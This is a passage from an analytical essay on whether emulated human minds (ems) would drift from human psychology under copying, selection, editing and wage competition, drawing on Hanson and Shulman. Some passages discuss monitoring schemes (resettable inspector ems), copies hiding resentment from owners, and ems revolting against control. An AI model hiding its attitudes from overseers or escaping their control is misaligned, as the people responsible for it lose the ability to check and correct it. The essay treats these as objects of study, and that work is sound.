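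The change in behaviour was still large. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most foxes in the original population were fearful, aggressive or both when people approached them, but their descendants came to react the opposite way.

The critics cast more doubt on another famous claim, that breeding for tameness also produced floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Lord and colleagues found that several of these traits had already appeared in Canada. Ears that stayed floppy for longer were about equally rare in selected and unselected foxes, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Curled tails were more common in the selected foxes, at 9% against 1%, but Lord and colleagues argue that chance can cause large differences in populations descended from so few animals. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* later found, in a small sample, that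 farmed foxes' skulls differed more from those of wild foxes than the two farmed groups differed from each other.

Chance would matter for ems too. If the founder of the largest clan happened to be afraid of dogs, billions of ems would be afraid of dogs, though no employer had wanted it.

### From foxes to ems

The foxes show that people can transform a population's usual temperament by watching behaviour and choosing which animals breed, without editing or a theory of the brain. But selection requires individuals that differ and can reproduce. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, few of them would breed in captivity and the experiment ended. Owners of ems wouldn't have this problem, because people already differ enormously and ems can be copied without mating.

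Owners choosing whom to copy would also change a population much faster than breeders could. The tamest 10% of a normally distributed population average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If heritability were 0.3 (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the spread stayed the same, breeding from that 10% would raise the mean by about 0.53 standard deviations per generation, or about 5.3 over ten generations. Owners who scanned the 1,000 most docile people in the world would get the same change in one step. A copy inherits all of its original's docility, whatever caused it, so heritability is effectively 1 and the copies would be as docile, on average, as the people scanned.

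Breeding can go further than copying in one respect, though. Each fox gets a new mixture of its parents' genes, so a late generation can contain animals tamer than any founder. An owner who admires one founder's patience and another's gift for mathematics can copy both people but can't combine them into one. So however carefully owners choose founders, no em will be more docile at the moment of scanning than the most docile person they found.

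### Copies keep what they learn

That limit no longer holds after scanning, because copies of the same person start to live different lives. Fox breeders lose whatever a fox has learned with each new generation, but an em's file includes the effects of its experience, so an owner can select for those effects repeatedly.

The members of a clan all start from the same scan, so they have no genetic differences. Heritability among them would be zero, and a breeder would achieve nothing by selection. But an owner choosing which em to copy can select for any measured difference to the extent that it lasts, whether it came from genes, teaching or an argument with a friend.

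Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary widely and finished workers who vary little, since they can train many copies in different ways and then copy only the best. If 100 copies of a lawyer go through different apprenticeships, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the trainees' average. Some of that lead will be luck. If half of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences, copies of the winner will be about 1.25 standard deviations better than the average trainee. The employer can then put 100 of those copies through another round.

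The gain from selection is measured relative to the spread among trainees, which may be small when they all begin with the same memories. The gains should also shrink once a lawyer has learned most of what an apprenticeship can teach. But an owner could also select for attitudes, by keeping whichever copy was least troubled by the ending of the others. Hanson expects owners to copy whole teams, so they could also favour teams whose members would sacrifice themselves for one another.

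Every step in such a process would be ordinary human learning, so the em would keep its human mechanisms, but it might still become someone no human life would have produced. People's experiences push them in many directions, and nobody can relive a decade a hundred times and keep only the version that left them most content to be replaced. The owner also couldn't be sure of finding that version, since the copy that seemed most content might just be the best at hiding its resentment.

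Aging limits this process. Ten five-year apprenticeships would take a kilo-em about 18 days of outside time, but the last winner would be fifty subjective years older than the original, and closer to the age at which Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete. An owner could return to a younger saved copy at any time, but would lose everything the later rounds had added.

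## Would competition force changes, and what could hold them back?

An employer who prefers ordinary human minds might still end up running altered ones, because rivals with altered ems could charge less. The strength of this pressure depends mostly on wages. An em that earns well above its running costs can stay in work despite being slightly worse at its job than a competitor, but one that barely covers those costs can't.

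### Wages near the cost of hardware

Hanson explained in 1994 how copying would push wages down, using the example of an em who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to a new copy whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Suppose (the figures are invented) that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and the hardware to run one costs $20,000. A copy could borrow the money for its hardware, repay the loan from its wages and live well on the rest, so she makes one. The same reasoning applies to later copies, but each has to charge a little less to find clients, so the wage falls until it reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

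Even if most lawyers refused to do this, the outcome would be the same, because a few willing ems are enough, provided they can't conspire to keep wages up. Hanson expects a large share of all contract lawyers to be copies of a single em. Prices may stay higher for work that takes long training, because sellers have to recover the cost of that training, much as software companies have to recover the cost of development.

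Economists now reach similar results for AI. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) concludes that once computers can do all valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing that would do the same job. Zhu's *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (2026) explains that wages don't fall to zero because, although making another copy costs almost nothing, running it takes hardware, so the price of hardware sets the wage. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* adds that some essential input may be scarce and hard to expand. If that input were land, each extra worker sharing it would produce less, and wages might barely cover the cost of keeping a worker going.

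At such wages, a small difference in productivity can decide which ems get to run at all. Carl Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a slightly better lineage of ems could outbid the others for hardware. Say two clans of lawyers each earn $21,000 a copy and pay $20,000 for hardware. If one clan finds a way to do 10% more work, it earns $23,100 a copy and can profitably rent hardware at any price below that. It therefore keeps making copies until the rent passes $21,000, when the other clan can no longer pay. A human lawyer who is 10% less productive than her rivals just earns less, but an em in that position has to stop working and either end or retire to a very slow speed.

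Hanson's wage forecast allows for a wider margin. An em that earned twice its costs could fall 10% behind its rivals and survive until hardware became much more expensive. Ems with savings would be safer still. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson as saying that someone who limits their copying could turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth". So competition would shape what most ems are like, but a rich minority could stay as they wished as long as everyone else respected their property.

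Hanson thinks selection would favour the ems who get the best long-run return on everything they spend, not simply those who make the most copies. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a smaller share of the world's wealth. Ems who copy themselves recklessly, because they like having copies around, would multiply for a while and then lose out too. Since spending on leisure also counts, a habit that helps an em work could survive while other comforts disappear.

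In the same essay, Hanson mentions a quicker way to change what ems value. An investor could experiment on saved copies with crude methods, such as the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture. He doesn't advocate this, but he thinks that if it worked, someone would probably do it. He also suspects that nobody would need to, because ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough.

### Shulman's argument

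Shulman gives much more weight to such experiments, but he starts with a way of using copies that doesn't alter the em's mind. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An owner who saves an em regularly can choose the save from when it worked best, run a fresh copy of it for each short task, and delete each copy afterwards to free the hardware for the next. If a job needs preparation, the owner can save the em again after it has read the documents and copy that version. Shulman thinks this might increase output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. But the gain comes only once, because making more copies doesn't make each one work any better.

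An owner could accumulate gains by training or editing thousands or millions of copies in different ways and using the best as the template for the next round. Shulman expects most of the edited copies to be impaired or mentally ill, so the owner would have to be free to delete the failures and reuse their hardware. Some improvements would work only in copies of the same person, so a clan of copies that had been through many rounds would have advantages its competitors couldn't imitate.

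All of this creates enormous numbers of short-lived copies, and an em that cared mainly about itself would try to escape deletion. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Ems might not need a new motive for such sacrifice at the start. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere. He also imagines that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even an em that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another, and training could strengthen that concern.

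Loyalty would also help pay for the research. If an improved em copied itself as often as it could, wages in its trade would soon fall to the cost of hardware, and its developer would earn very little. Members of a superorganism would avoid excess copying without being forced to by a court, and the profits could fund the next round of experiments.

A government could ban superorganisms, but it would then have to compete with countries that didn't. If em economies grow as fast as Shulman and Hanson expect, a permissive country might soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Shulman also imagines a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy completely but lead to retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's own population. A 90% chance of death would deter self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletion and rebuild its members using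 the spoils. The example seems overstated, since a completely destroyed enemy leaves few spoils, and Hanson expects ems to fear the destruction of war even if they don't fear death.

Shulman's claim about risky edits matters most for the human-mind premise. He argues that if an edit makes ems more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it. Suppose an edit raises output by 10% and drives one copy in 50 insane. An owner who deletes the failures at once still gets 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078 times the old output from the same hardware, so the edit is profitable. Owners still have some reason to prevent insanity, because it lowers output, but they have no commercial reason to prevent a change of values if the work stays good.

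Human history provides some evidence against the idea that subsistence competition must make minds inhuman. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* traces human values to Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until most of their members barely survive. Hanson observes that most humans lived at subsistence level before the industrial era. They still fell in love, made friends and told stories. But nobody could edit them, restart them from a copy saved on a good morning or try a change on a million copies. Their history shows that human motives can survive poverty when people vary only through genes and upbringing, which is a much weaker test than an em population would face.

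### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He mainly disputed that ems would need shared values to benefit from copying and deletion, or that groups with shared values would grow large enough to run a civilisation.

He argues that property, contracts and trade can provide much of the benefit. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough from their land, and the system worked without them being devoted to one another. Ems could do better than farmers because an em can agree, before its copies exist, that each will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Since clans would already need property rights to protect themselves from other clans, applying the same rights among copies would require little extra.

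If Hanson is right about this, ems would be under less pressure to become devoted members of a group. He expects some selection for ems who accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than total loyalty would require. But ems would still be under pressure to adopt profitable edits. An em can sign a contract to have its copies altered, tested and ended, just as it can for an hour of their accounting work. Contracts also create the competitive market in which a less productive clan can't afford hardware.

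Hanson's objection is that shared values are hard to maintain across large groups. He doubts that a mind's values sit in a small separate file that someone could simply load into every copy. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values tend to change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He sees the same pattern in nature and in business, where a single body or firm is far more united than a species or nation. But if copies of one em keep acquiring different values as they adapt to different jobs, their values are also drifting, in many directions at once.

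His point about innovation affects both questions. The safest way Shulman gives to keep copies loyal is to run each one briefly and then replace it from a central version. Copies that last longer learn the details of different jobs, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An em that is best on average across ten jobs may be worse at each job than a specialist in it. This makes a large uniform group less competitive and gives owners a reason to let ems keep changing.

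Only Hanson's argument about agility directly supports the view that ems would keep a human psychology. Genes and culture have adapted people to work in loyal teams over a very long time, so he suspects that making ems more loyal than ordinary humans would weaken something else, such as quickness of mind. He gives no measurements, though, and human loyalty may be limited for a different reason. A person who dies for the group usually leaves fewer descendants than one who doesn't, so evolution would have limited self-sacrifice even if greater loyalty didn't impair thinking. An em who ends for its clan leaves behind a million others with the same mind. If human loyalty is limited for this evolutionary reason, ems might be made more loyal without losing much else.

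In a note added to the post, Hanson accepts that copies of one intensively trained em may do all the work in some range of jobs, and that these copies would find it a little easier to agree on values. He sees no reason for that agreement to spread much further. He doesn't address Shulman's most important claim about drift, which concerns the pressure to adopt risky edits.

### Saved copies as a brake

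The simplest way to stop an em from changing is to delete it and start again from a saved copy. Shulman suggests doing this after every short period of work to prevent "ideological drift". Guive Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that people could also reset AI systems whose goals had drifted.

Storing a saved emulation costs little, so the main drawback of resetting to it is lost learning. Hanson estimates that using spurs, which are copies made for one short task, cuts the cost of the task by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from it. That trade-off is good for checking invoices but would be bad for a lawyer whose clients, colleagues and laws keep changing, because every reset would return the lawyer to the day of the last save. Eventually the owner would have to train and save a newer version.

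Changes can build up from one template to the next. A million spurs from one saved lawyer may all have the same psychology, but the next template can differ from the last. If owners always choose the most profitable version, the whole workforce will change with the template, even though no individual em lives long enough to change. Resetting also preserves whatever was saved, human or not, so an em restored to the day after a damaging edit will keep that edit forever. To preserve a human psychology, someone would have to keep returning to an early, unedited scan and pay to retrain it each time, while competitors built on their latest models.

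### Clans and colleagues as brakes

A clan might refuse to sell versions of itself that it no longer recognised. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families, and thinks some clans would centralise decisions about copying to control prices. That central control could also let them veto edits. Staying similar also helps a clan advise its members about jobs or marriages, because it can use records of what happened to earlier copies. The advice will fit a member less well if an edit has made that member unlike the rest.

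A clan that stayed loyal to its original character would lose work. A rich clan might accept that. A clan living near subsistence would lose hardware to clans that cared less about staying the same, and over time most ems would come from clans with a weak attachment to their original character. Even a clan determined not to change judges each new version by its current values. If members accept a slightly less jealous copy, and those copies later accept an even less jealous one, the clan can sincerely approve of every step. Its loyalty might therefore preserve a name, a sense of humour and childhood memories while its motives gradually changed.

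Ems also have a reason to stay alike because they need to work together. An em that no longer understood embarrassment or sarcasm would be hard to work with. Ems may also be able to read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity, which would presumably be harder if one of those areas had been reshaped. The first em to change would face these problems with all its colleagues, because none of them would have changed yet.

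But the protection depends on whom an em has to get along with. In the larger labour markets, Hanson expects owners to create whole teams together, end or retire them together and almost never split them up, and their members would socialise mostly with each other. An owner could then edit a whole team at once, and its members would remain compatible with one another even as they became odd to outsiders. Compatibility also mainly requires human mechanisms for talking, reading faces and taking turns, so ems could stop minding their own replacement and still understand each other.

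### Liability

Courts could make owners or clans pay for harm that an altered em causes. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson raises the possibility of holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. In *The Age of Em*, he expects that clans would usually be held liable. Lenders could apply similar pressure by refusing to deal with any member of a family after one copy deliberately defaulted.

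Liability could cancel the gain from a dangerous edit. Suppose an edit earns a clan an extra $1,000 a year per copy, but each year one altered copy in 10,000 commits a fraud that costs its victims $20 million. The expected damage is $2,000 a year per copy, so the clan will reject the edit if it has to pay for the damage and adopt it if it can leave the loss with the victims. The clan's insurer would have a reason to investigate edits before covering them. It could test them in simulations, since Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional tests that they can't distinguish from reality.

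Liability gives clans a reason to keep ems reliable, though, and an em can be reliable without being very human. An edit that removes ambition, grief or the wish for children harms nobody who could sue, and an insurer might offer a discount for it if it made ems more predictable. Human employees commit fraud, lose their tempers and sometimes rebel. If clans had to pay for the damage when a million copies behaved this way, liability could push them to move ems away from normal human psychology.

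### Regulation and global coordination

A government could ban edits, or reduce the competitive pressure to make them by limiting copies or setting a minimum wage. These measures would raise prices for customers and prevent some ems from being created. Copying is the source of the pressure, so limiting it would let ems earn well above their running costs. They could then still cover those costs if they were slower, moodier or wanted more holidays than a rival. Owners could still make changes they wanted for reasons other than competition. A ban on edits would prevent this, but owners could still select the copies that experience had changed most usefully.

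In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson warns that keeping em wages above running costs would increase the profit from owning an em as a slave. He compares ems to Russian peasants at a time when land became plentiful and workers scarce. Competition would normally have raised the peasants' wages, so the ruling class had a strong reason to tie them to the land. A minimum wage meant to protect human psychology would therefore need effective laws against slavery. Without them, it might give more control over em minds to people who wanted to alter them.

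Enforcement would be difficult too. Hanson thinks limits on copying would require strong surveillance, and he noted in 1994 that people could use cryptography to hide illegal copies. Shulman suggests a government might need em police, perhaps a superorganism chosen for its stable values. A superorganism would itself be one of the least human forms of em society, even if it helped keep other ems human.

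A national ban can also fail because other countries allow what it forbids. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson discusses laws against scanning children. An em economy might want children's flexible minds, even though the early scans would kill the children. He argues that if scanning children were very productive, the few places that allowed it would soon dominate, and other places would allow it beforehand to avoid falling behind. He concludes that only global coordination could prevent this. Hanson and Shulman disagree about superorganisms but agree about this mechanism, which would apply equally to a valuable edit.

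Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farming societies usually won fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people probably wouldn't have chosen that. Assadi thinks three things could prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation among independent states, or weapons that favour defence so much that a poorer country can safely ignore its rivals.

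Assadi shows how to build a forecast without offering one. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50% chance, strong cooperation a 40% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. If competition prevails whenever all three are missing, the chance that it prevails is at least 21%. A person would need to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

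Some cases suggest that rules can restrain competition. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer, and have kept these rules despite the economic cost. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya in Turkey solved a problem of overfishing without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. But present-day countries are rich enough to tolerate expensive rules, and fishers can spot a boat in the wrong place much more easily than anyone could spot an edit to an em inside a sealed data centre.

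Shulman proposes that rival powers staff joint inspection teams with copies of their own trusted ems. The teams would monitor and test everyone, and any member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public so that nobody could smuggle out secrets, and regular resets would wipe whatever else the inspectors had learned. He imagines there might be one inspector for each of the other residents. If the inspectors ran at the same speed as the people they watched, about half of all computing would go to supervision, and everyone else would have to pay for it.

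Such a system could outlaw risky edits and end the competition that made them attractive. It could also make a dictatorship permanent, as Shulman acknowledges. Either way, it would enforce the values its inspectors had when their minds were saved, so it would protect human psychology only if those inspectors, and the ems they protected, were still psychologically human at that point. Shulman advises selecting, testing and training the earliest ems carefully, before competition changes them. If Hanson's doubts about large groups are right, and shared values are too hard to maintain across a civilisation, ems are less likely to merge into one superorganism, but this way of stopping drift is also less likely to work.

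### Drift through culture

Culture could change what ems want even if a ban on edits were perfectly enforced. Hanson has long argued that people's norms and values come largely from their culture, and in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he applies this to ems and AIs. If we make digital minds in our own image, they will learn what is admirable or shameful from the society around them. When that society changes, they will change too, even if every simulated neuron works exactly as it did in the original person.

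Hanson uses "cultural drift" more narrowly than the rest of this discussion does. He means that a culture's norms move away from what helps it survive, and his main example is falling birth rates. He thinks this happens when cultures change quickly from within, vary little from one another and face weak selection. He expects selection to be much stronger among emulations, since poverty, war and disease could again destroy a badly adapted culture. Cheap communication would make their cultures more alike, but differences in how groups handle the arrival of emulations might add variety. He sees no reason for the natural rate of internal change to differ much from ours, after adjusting for the faster pace of their world.

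In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that capitalism could end cultural drift among AIs or ems, provided people neither protect them from competition nor force them to follow human culture. But strong selection might end the drift and still move ems further from human psychology, because a culture well adapted to em life could be very different from any human one.

Hanson's view of tight human control shows the same conflict. He considers this control a drawback, because ems who can't form their own cultures will go on sharing ours and its mistakes. Anyone who wants to use ems as a bridge case might welcome that, since shared norms would keep ems closer to people. Hanson thinks the control would last only until the ems revolted. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues more generally that descendants have always changed their values over their ancestors' objections, and that preventing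 this would take unprecedented power over them.

Cultural change can alter deep motives. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson answers critics who think people would never accept em life, including the reviewer Steven Poole, who said he would regard destructive scanning as a threat of murder. Hanson points out that foragers would have found farmers' marriage, property and war just as unacceptable, as farmers would have found modern offices and elections. Farming values took tens of thousands of years to develop, but industrial ones took only a few centuries, and typical ems would experience thousands of years during their era. An em society could come to see resenting one's successor as childish or disgraceful. Many ems might then stop feeling that resentment, and the replacement argument would fail for them without any edits to their minds.

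But they would still have learned the new attitude by human mechanisms, and could probably learn another. If someone restored an early copy and raised it among people with older customs, the resentment might return. That would be much harder with a clan whose only surviving files were made after an edit.

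## How quickly could the changes add up?

Hanson's early em era lasts only a year or two by the human calendar, but a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would live through one or two thousand subjective years in that time. That could be long enough for minds to change a lot. If a human parliament took a year to pass a law on editing, the kilo-ems it covered would experience a thousand years before it passed.

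Nobody has data on how fast em minds would drift. A simple model with invented inputs can still show which unknowns matter most.

### A year of tests

Suppose an owner tries to improve an em in repeated rounds:

1. Edit the saved copy.
2. Run the edited version through one subjective year of ordinary work.
3. If it does better than the unedited version, keep the edit. Otherwise discard it.
4. Start again from the current best version.

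At kilo-em speed, a round in which a test copy lives through one subjective year takes about 8.8 hours, so about 1,000 rounds can follow one another in a calendar year. The em on file doesn't age, because the owner can apply the edit to the young saved copy and discard the test copy. Choosing among trained copies doesn't avoid aging, because the training itself takes subjective years.

Now assume that each adopted edit shifts some trait, such as resentment at being replaced, by 0.02 standard deviations, measured against the differences between people today. That is a small step. Methylphenidate moves healthy people's scores on thinking tests by about ten times as much. After *N* edits, the total shift is:

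- *N* × 0.02, if every edit pushes the same way
- typically about √*N* × 0.02, if each edit is equally likely to push the trait up or down

For 1,000 edits, this gives a shift of 20 standard deviations if every edit pushes in the same direction, but only about 0.6 if the directions are random, because random changes mostly cancel out. A shift of 20 has no human equivalent. If the trait follows a bell curve, the most extreme of 8 billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations from the average, and an average em would get that far after 315 edits, in just under four months. The schedule allows a shift of 20, but the owner would probably stop well before that, because once an em doesn't mind being replaced at all, the trait can't be reduced further.

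The ems might hardly notice the change. Even at this rate, the trait moves only half a standard deviation in 25 subjective years, about as much as in one generation of breeding in the fox calculation. A human inspector who visited once a month would see much larger changes, because 83 rounds would pass between visits.

### Failed edits and edits that interfere

The model so far assumes that every test succeeds, which is far too generous. Shulman expects most edits to do harm but gives no figure. If only one test in 100 yields a usable edit, the owner gets ten edits a year, and the trait moves by 0.2 at most.

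However, if an owner tests 100 different edits at once, each round has a 63% chance of producing at least one that works. Adopting one edit from each successful round gives about 630 edits a year, so a low success rate slows a rich owner much less than a poor one.

Edits may also interfere with each other. Hanson's comparison of the brain with tangled code suggests that they would. In his 2016 exchange with Smigrodzki, Hanson pointed out that programmers try to renew old software by refactoring it (reorganising the code without changing what it does), but that this is very hard and has only limited success. Interference could slow the owner down in at least two ways. Each edit might have less effect than the last, or each might make the next usable one harder to find.

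| Assumption | Edits adopted in a calendar year | Shift if all push one way | Typical shift if directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every test yields a usable edit | 1,000 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100 does, tested one at a time | 10 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 100 does, 100 tested side by side | about 630 | about 13 | 0.5 |
| Every test works, but each edit has 1% less effect than the last | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
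| The first edit takes one test to find, the second two, the third three and so on | 44 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

*All inputs are illustrative. Shifts are in standard deviations of the human population.*

Extra copies help with only one kind of interference. In the last row, testing 100 edits side by side would raise the total from 44 edits to nearly 400, and the shift from 0.9 to about 8. But if each edit has 1% less effect than the last, the shift cannot exceed 2.0, however many rounds the owner runs.

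### Whether the edits push the same way

Owners would adopt most edits because they improved the em's work, so a change of character would often be a side effect. Some edits might make an em more resentful and others less, so it matters whether they push in one direction on average.

A small bias in the direction of the edits can outweigh chance. If 55% of 1,000 edits reduce resentment and 45% increase it, the net effect is that of 100 edits, or 2.0 standard deviations, which is more than three times the typical random shift. The bias matters more as edits accumulate because its effect grows in proportion to their number, while the random shift grows only with the square root. At 1,000 edits, a split of 51.6% to 48.4% is enough to match the typical effect of chance.

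If the edits don't tilt in any one direction, even a thousand of them might leave an em recognisable. Suppose 100 unrelated traits each drifted randomly by about 0.63 units. The em would then be about 6.3 units from its original, measured as the square root of the summed squares, while two strangers picked at random would be about 14 units apart. So the em would still be more like its original than most people are like each other, at least on those traits.

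There are reasons to expect some motives to shift in the same direction across jobs. Most employers would presumably prefer workers who cope well with being copied, ended and replaced, whatever job they do. It is harder to see why making workers better at accounting, surgery or management would shift their taste for music in the same direction in each case.

The size of each step is as uncertain as its direction. In the comments on *everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization*, the post's author agrees that stepping in a random direction becomes less efficient in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. If an em has a trillion settings, a small random change to all of them would typically move it about a millionth as far towards the owner's goal as the best change of the same size. An unguided search would then need far longer than two years.

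But the author also warns that real problems with many dimensions almost never have such a tidy measure of distance. In a brain, changing how strongly cells respond to dopamine has a much larger effect than changing a trillion settings at random. An owner who uses these broad controls or can calculate gradients could take steps much larger than 0.02.

### Hanson's thousand tweaks

Hanson's wage forecast refers to 1,000 useful tweaks, which happens to be the number of rounds in the model. But in the forecast, 1,000 tweaks is a condition for wages to fall close to the cost of hardware, not a prediction of how fast owners will find edits. The number alone doesn't show how strong a tweak is, and one em need not use them all, since a tweak for night-shift guards may be useless to a lawyer.

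Suppose one em can combine 200 tweaks, of which 120 push a trait down and 80 push it up. If each tweak shifts the trait by 0.02 standard deviations, the net shift is 0.8 standard deviations downward. If each is as strong as the average effect of methylphenidate on thinking tests (about 0.2), the net shift is about 8. Hanson's "limited set of tweaks" could therefore produce either a slightly unusual person or someone far outside the human range.

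In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em* on how the em world would change over time, he expects an initial burst of exploration, after which the range of feasible tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value. This resembles the case in which each edit has 1% less effect than the last, where half of all the change comes from the first 69 edits, which take 25 days. Diminishing returns make the total change smaller, but most of it happens early, so they give little reason to hope that ems will at least stay human early on.

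"Little value" also means little value to an employer, which is a poor guide to how much a mind has changed. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, an edit that raises output by 1% could be worth making even if it removes something the original person cared about deeply.

### How long a test has to run

A one-year test would miss some serious problems. Among the Parkinson's patients who took dopamine agonists, compulsive gambling and similar behaviour often took years to appear. If owners insisted on five subjective years of testing, each round would take nearly two days, and 200 rounds would fit into a calendar year. With fifty-year tests, each round would take 18 days, and only 20 would fit. The largest possible shift would fall from 20 to 4 with five-year tests and to 0.4 with fifty-year tests.

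Owners who didn't want to wait that long could run the tests faster. Hanson thinks the cost of an em stays proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. At that speed, a subjective year passes in 32 seconds and fifty years in 26 minutes. Hardware that can put 1,000 ems through one-year tests side by side, each at 1,000 times human speed, could instead put one em through 1,000 one-year tests in a row at a million times human speed. Both would take 8.8 hours and cost about the same, but in the series each test could build on the result of the one before.

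This wouldn't work for every job, because an em's colleagues would have to speed up with it, and a factory or a human customer couldn't. An owner could test a closed team of programmers this way more easily than a salesperson whose clients think at different speeds.

Owners might not need long tests for short-lived ems. Most ems at work would be spurs, many of them lasting a single working day. An edit that causes compulsions after five years would not affect a spur that lasts a day, so an owner could test the edit for one twelve-hour day, which takes 43 seconds at kilo-em speed, and use it only on spurs. The long-lived ems from which the spurs are copied could keep their original settings. Within days, most of the ems at work at any moment could then have altered minds, while their managers were still close to human.

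### What the tests would cost

A small improvement is hard to tell apart from luck. Suppose an edit improves an em's work by 0.02 standard deviations, and identical copies vary in their results as much as different people do. The owner would need about 40,000 edited copies and as many unedited ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain by the usual statistical standard. Copies of one file doing the same job should vary less, and if they vary a tenth as much, 400 in each group are enough.

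The difference matters even to a large clan. A million kilo-ems live a billion subjective years in each calendar year. Testing 100 edits in each of 1,000 rounds, with 400 copies per edit, would use 40 million of those years, or about 4% of the clan's annual capacity. With 40,000 copies per edit, the same tests would use 4 billion years, or four times that capacity. An owner could greatly reduce the computing needed by dropping obvious failures early or looking only for larger improvements. Small clans would still struggle to run such tests and might have to buy edits from others.

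These figures assume Hanson's cheap hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimated that one human-speed em would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips. At that rate, testing 400 copies for one subjective year would use the equivalent of 4 to 16 million chips for a year, and the model would be irrelevant to almost everyone.

The amount of hardware needed to run an em might fall quickly, however. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* quotes Hanson, who expects developers to try many ways of cutting corners in the emulation, "checking to see that their bot stayed sane". He thinks they would easily improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude at first, but would soon find further gains hard to come by. A thousandfold gain would let an em run on 10 to 40 chips.

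Shortcuts could also change an em's character by accident, because it is much easier to keep an em sane than to keep it the same person.

### Spread by growth and spread by replacement

Finding an edit changes one saved file. How soon it changes the em population depends on how it spreads.

Suppose the economy and the em population double every month, and an improved lineage starts as one em in a thousand. It grows 10% faster than the rest, so it doubles 1.1 times a month. To reach half the population, it needs about ten more doublings than the others, and it gains a tenth of a doubling on them each month, so this would take about 100 months, or just over eight years. After two years, when Hanson's early em era might be over, the lineage would make up only about 0.5% of ems.

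Competition for hardware could make this much faster. If the improved lineage can outbid the others for every newly built computer, it will make up half the population in one month, because the total number of computers doubles each month.

Replacement could be even faster. A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em* argued that a slightly better em could take over a whole industry, because no company would turn down an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power. The researchers who made it could charge 5% of its wages until someone produced a better one.

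Spurs make replacement especially easy. An employer who starts each working day with fresh copies can switch to a new file the next morning. The old copies were going to end or retire anyway, so nobody has to dismiss or retrain them.

Long-lived ems would slow the build-up of changes. An employer who replaced an experienced manager with a new version of the same person would lose the manager's experience. Editing the manager's file directly would avoid that loss, but its owner would have to check that the edit still worked after the manager's years of separate learning.

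If an edit works in only one clan, that clan must also win jobs from the others before the edit can spread. *Variations* predicts that new tweaks, among other causes, will help the top few clans increase their share of the economy, but only slowly. But if most clans find their own ways to make their members mind replacement less, nearly all ems can change while every clan keeps the same share of the work. The eight-year figure would apply only if one lineage had an advantage that the others could neither buy nor match, and if that lineage couldn't outbid them for hardware.

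### The inputs that decide the result

Owners can compensate for failed edits by testing more copies. The speed of change therefore depends much less on the share of edits that fail than on how consistently useful edits push a trait in one direction, how well many edits work together, and how long each test has to last.

Researchers could start studying consistency now by retraining copies of one language model for a hundred unrelated jobs and measuring traits that none of the training was meant to change. If honesty or patience shifted the same way in most copies, that would be some evidence of a tilt, but weak evidence about ems, because a language model contains many characters. A better test would be to make many different edits to one em, keep those that improved its work, and check whether its attitudes had shifted in a common direction.

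An experimenter could test how well edits combine by applying them singly, in pairs and then all together, and comparing the combined effect with the sum of the separate ones. Models of the fly brain are already good enough for a crude version of this test. In language models, pushing two traits at once sometimes weakened both, so some interference is likely. But we don't know from this whether the total would level off after ten edits or after a thousand.

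How long a test must run depends on how long bad edits take to show their effects. Long studies of patients on drugs or brain stimulation give some idea, though they cover few kinds of change. Once ems existed, an owner could run a varied set of edited copies for fifty subjective years, which would take 18 days at kilo-em speed, and record when each one failed. If nearly all the failures came in the first subjective year, commercial owners would have little reason to test for longer.

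## Which human traits would go first, and which would last?

A trait is likely to weaken early if employers in many jobs would gain from weakening it and can do so without breaking something they need. Hanson bases his forecast mostly on how hard each trait is to change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Scott Alexander give more weight to whether each trait would still be useful, and describe much stranger minds than he does.

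### Capacities and inclinations

Hanson thinks ems will probably keep all the big human capacities but have weaker inclinations, for example towards art, sex and parenting.

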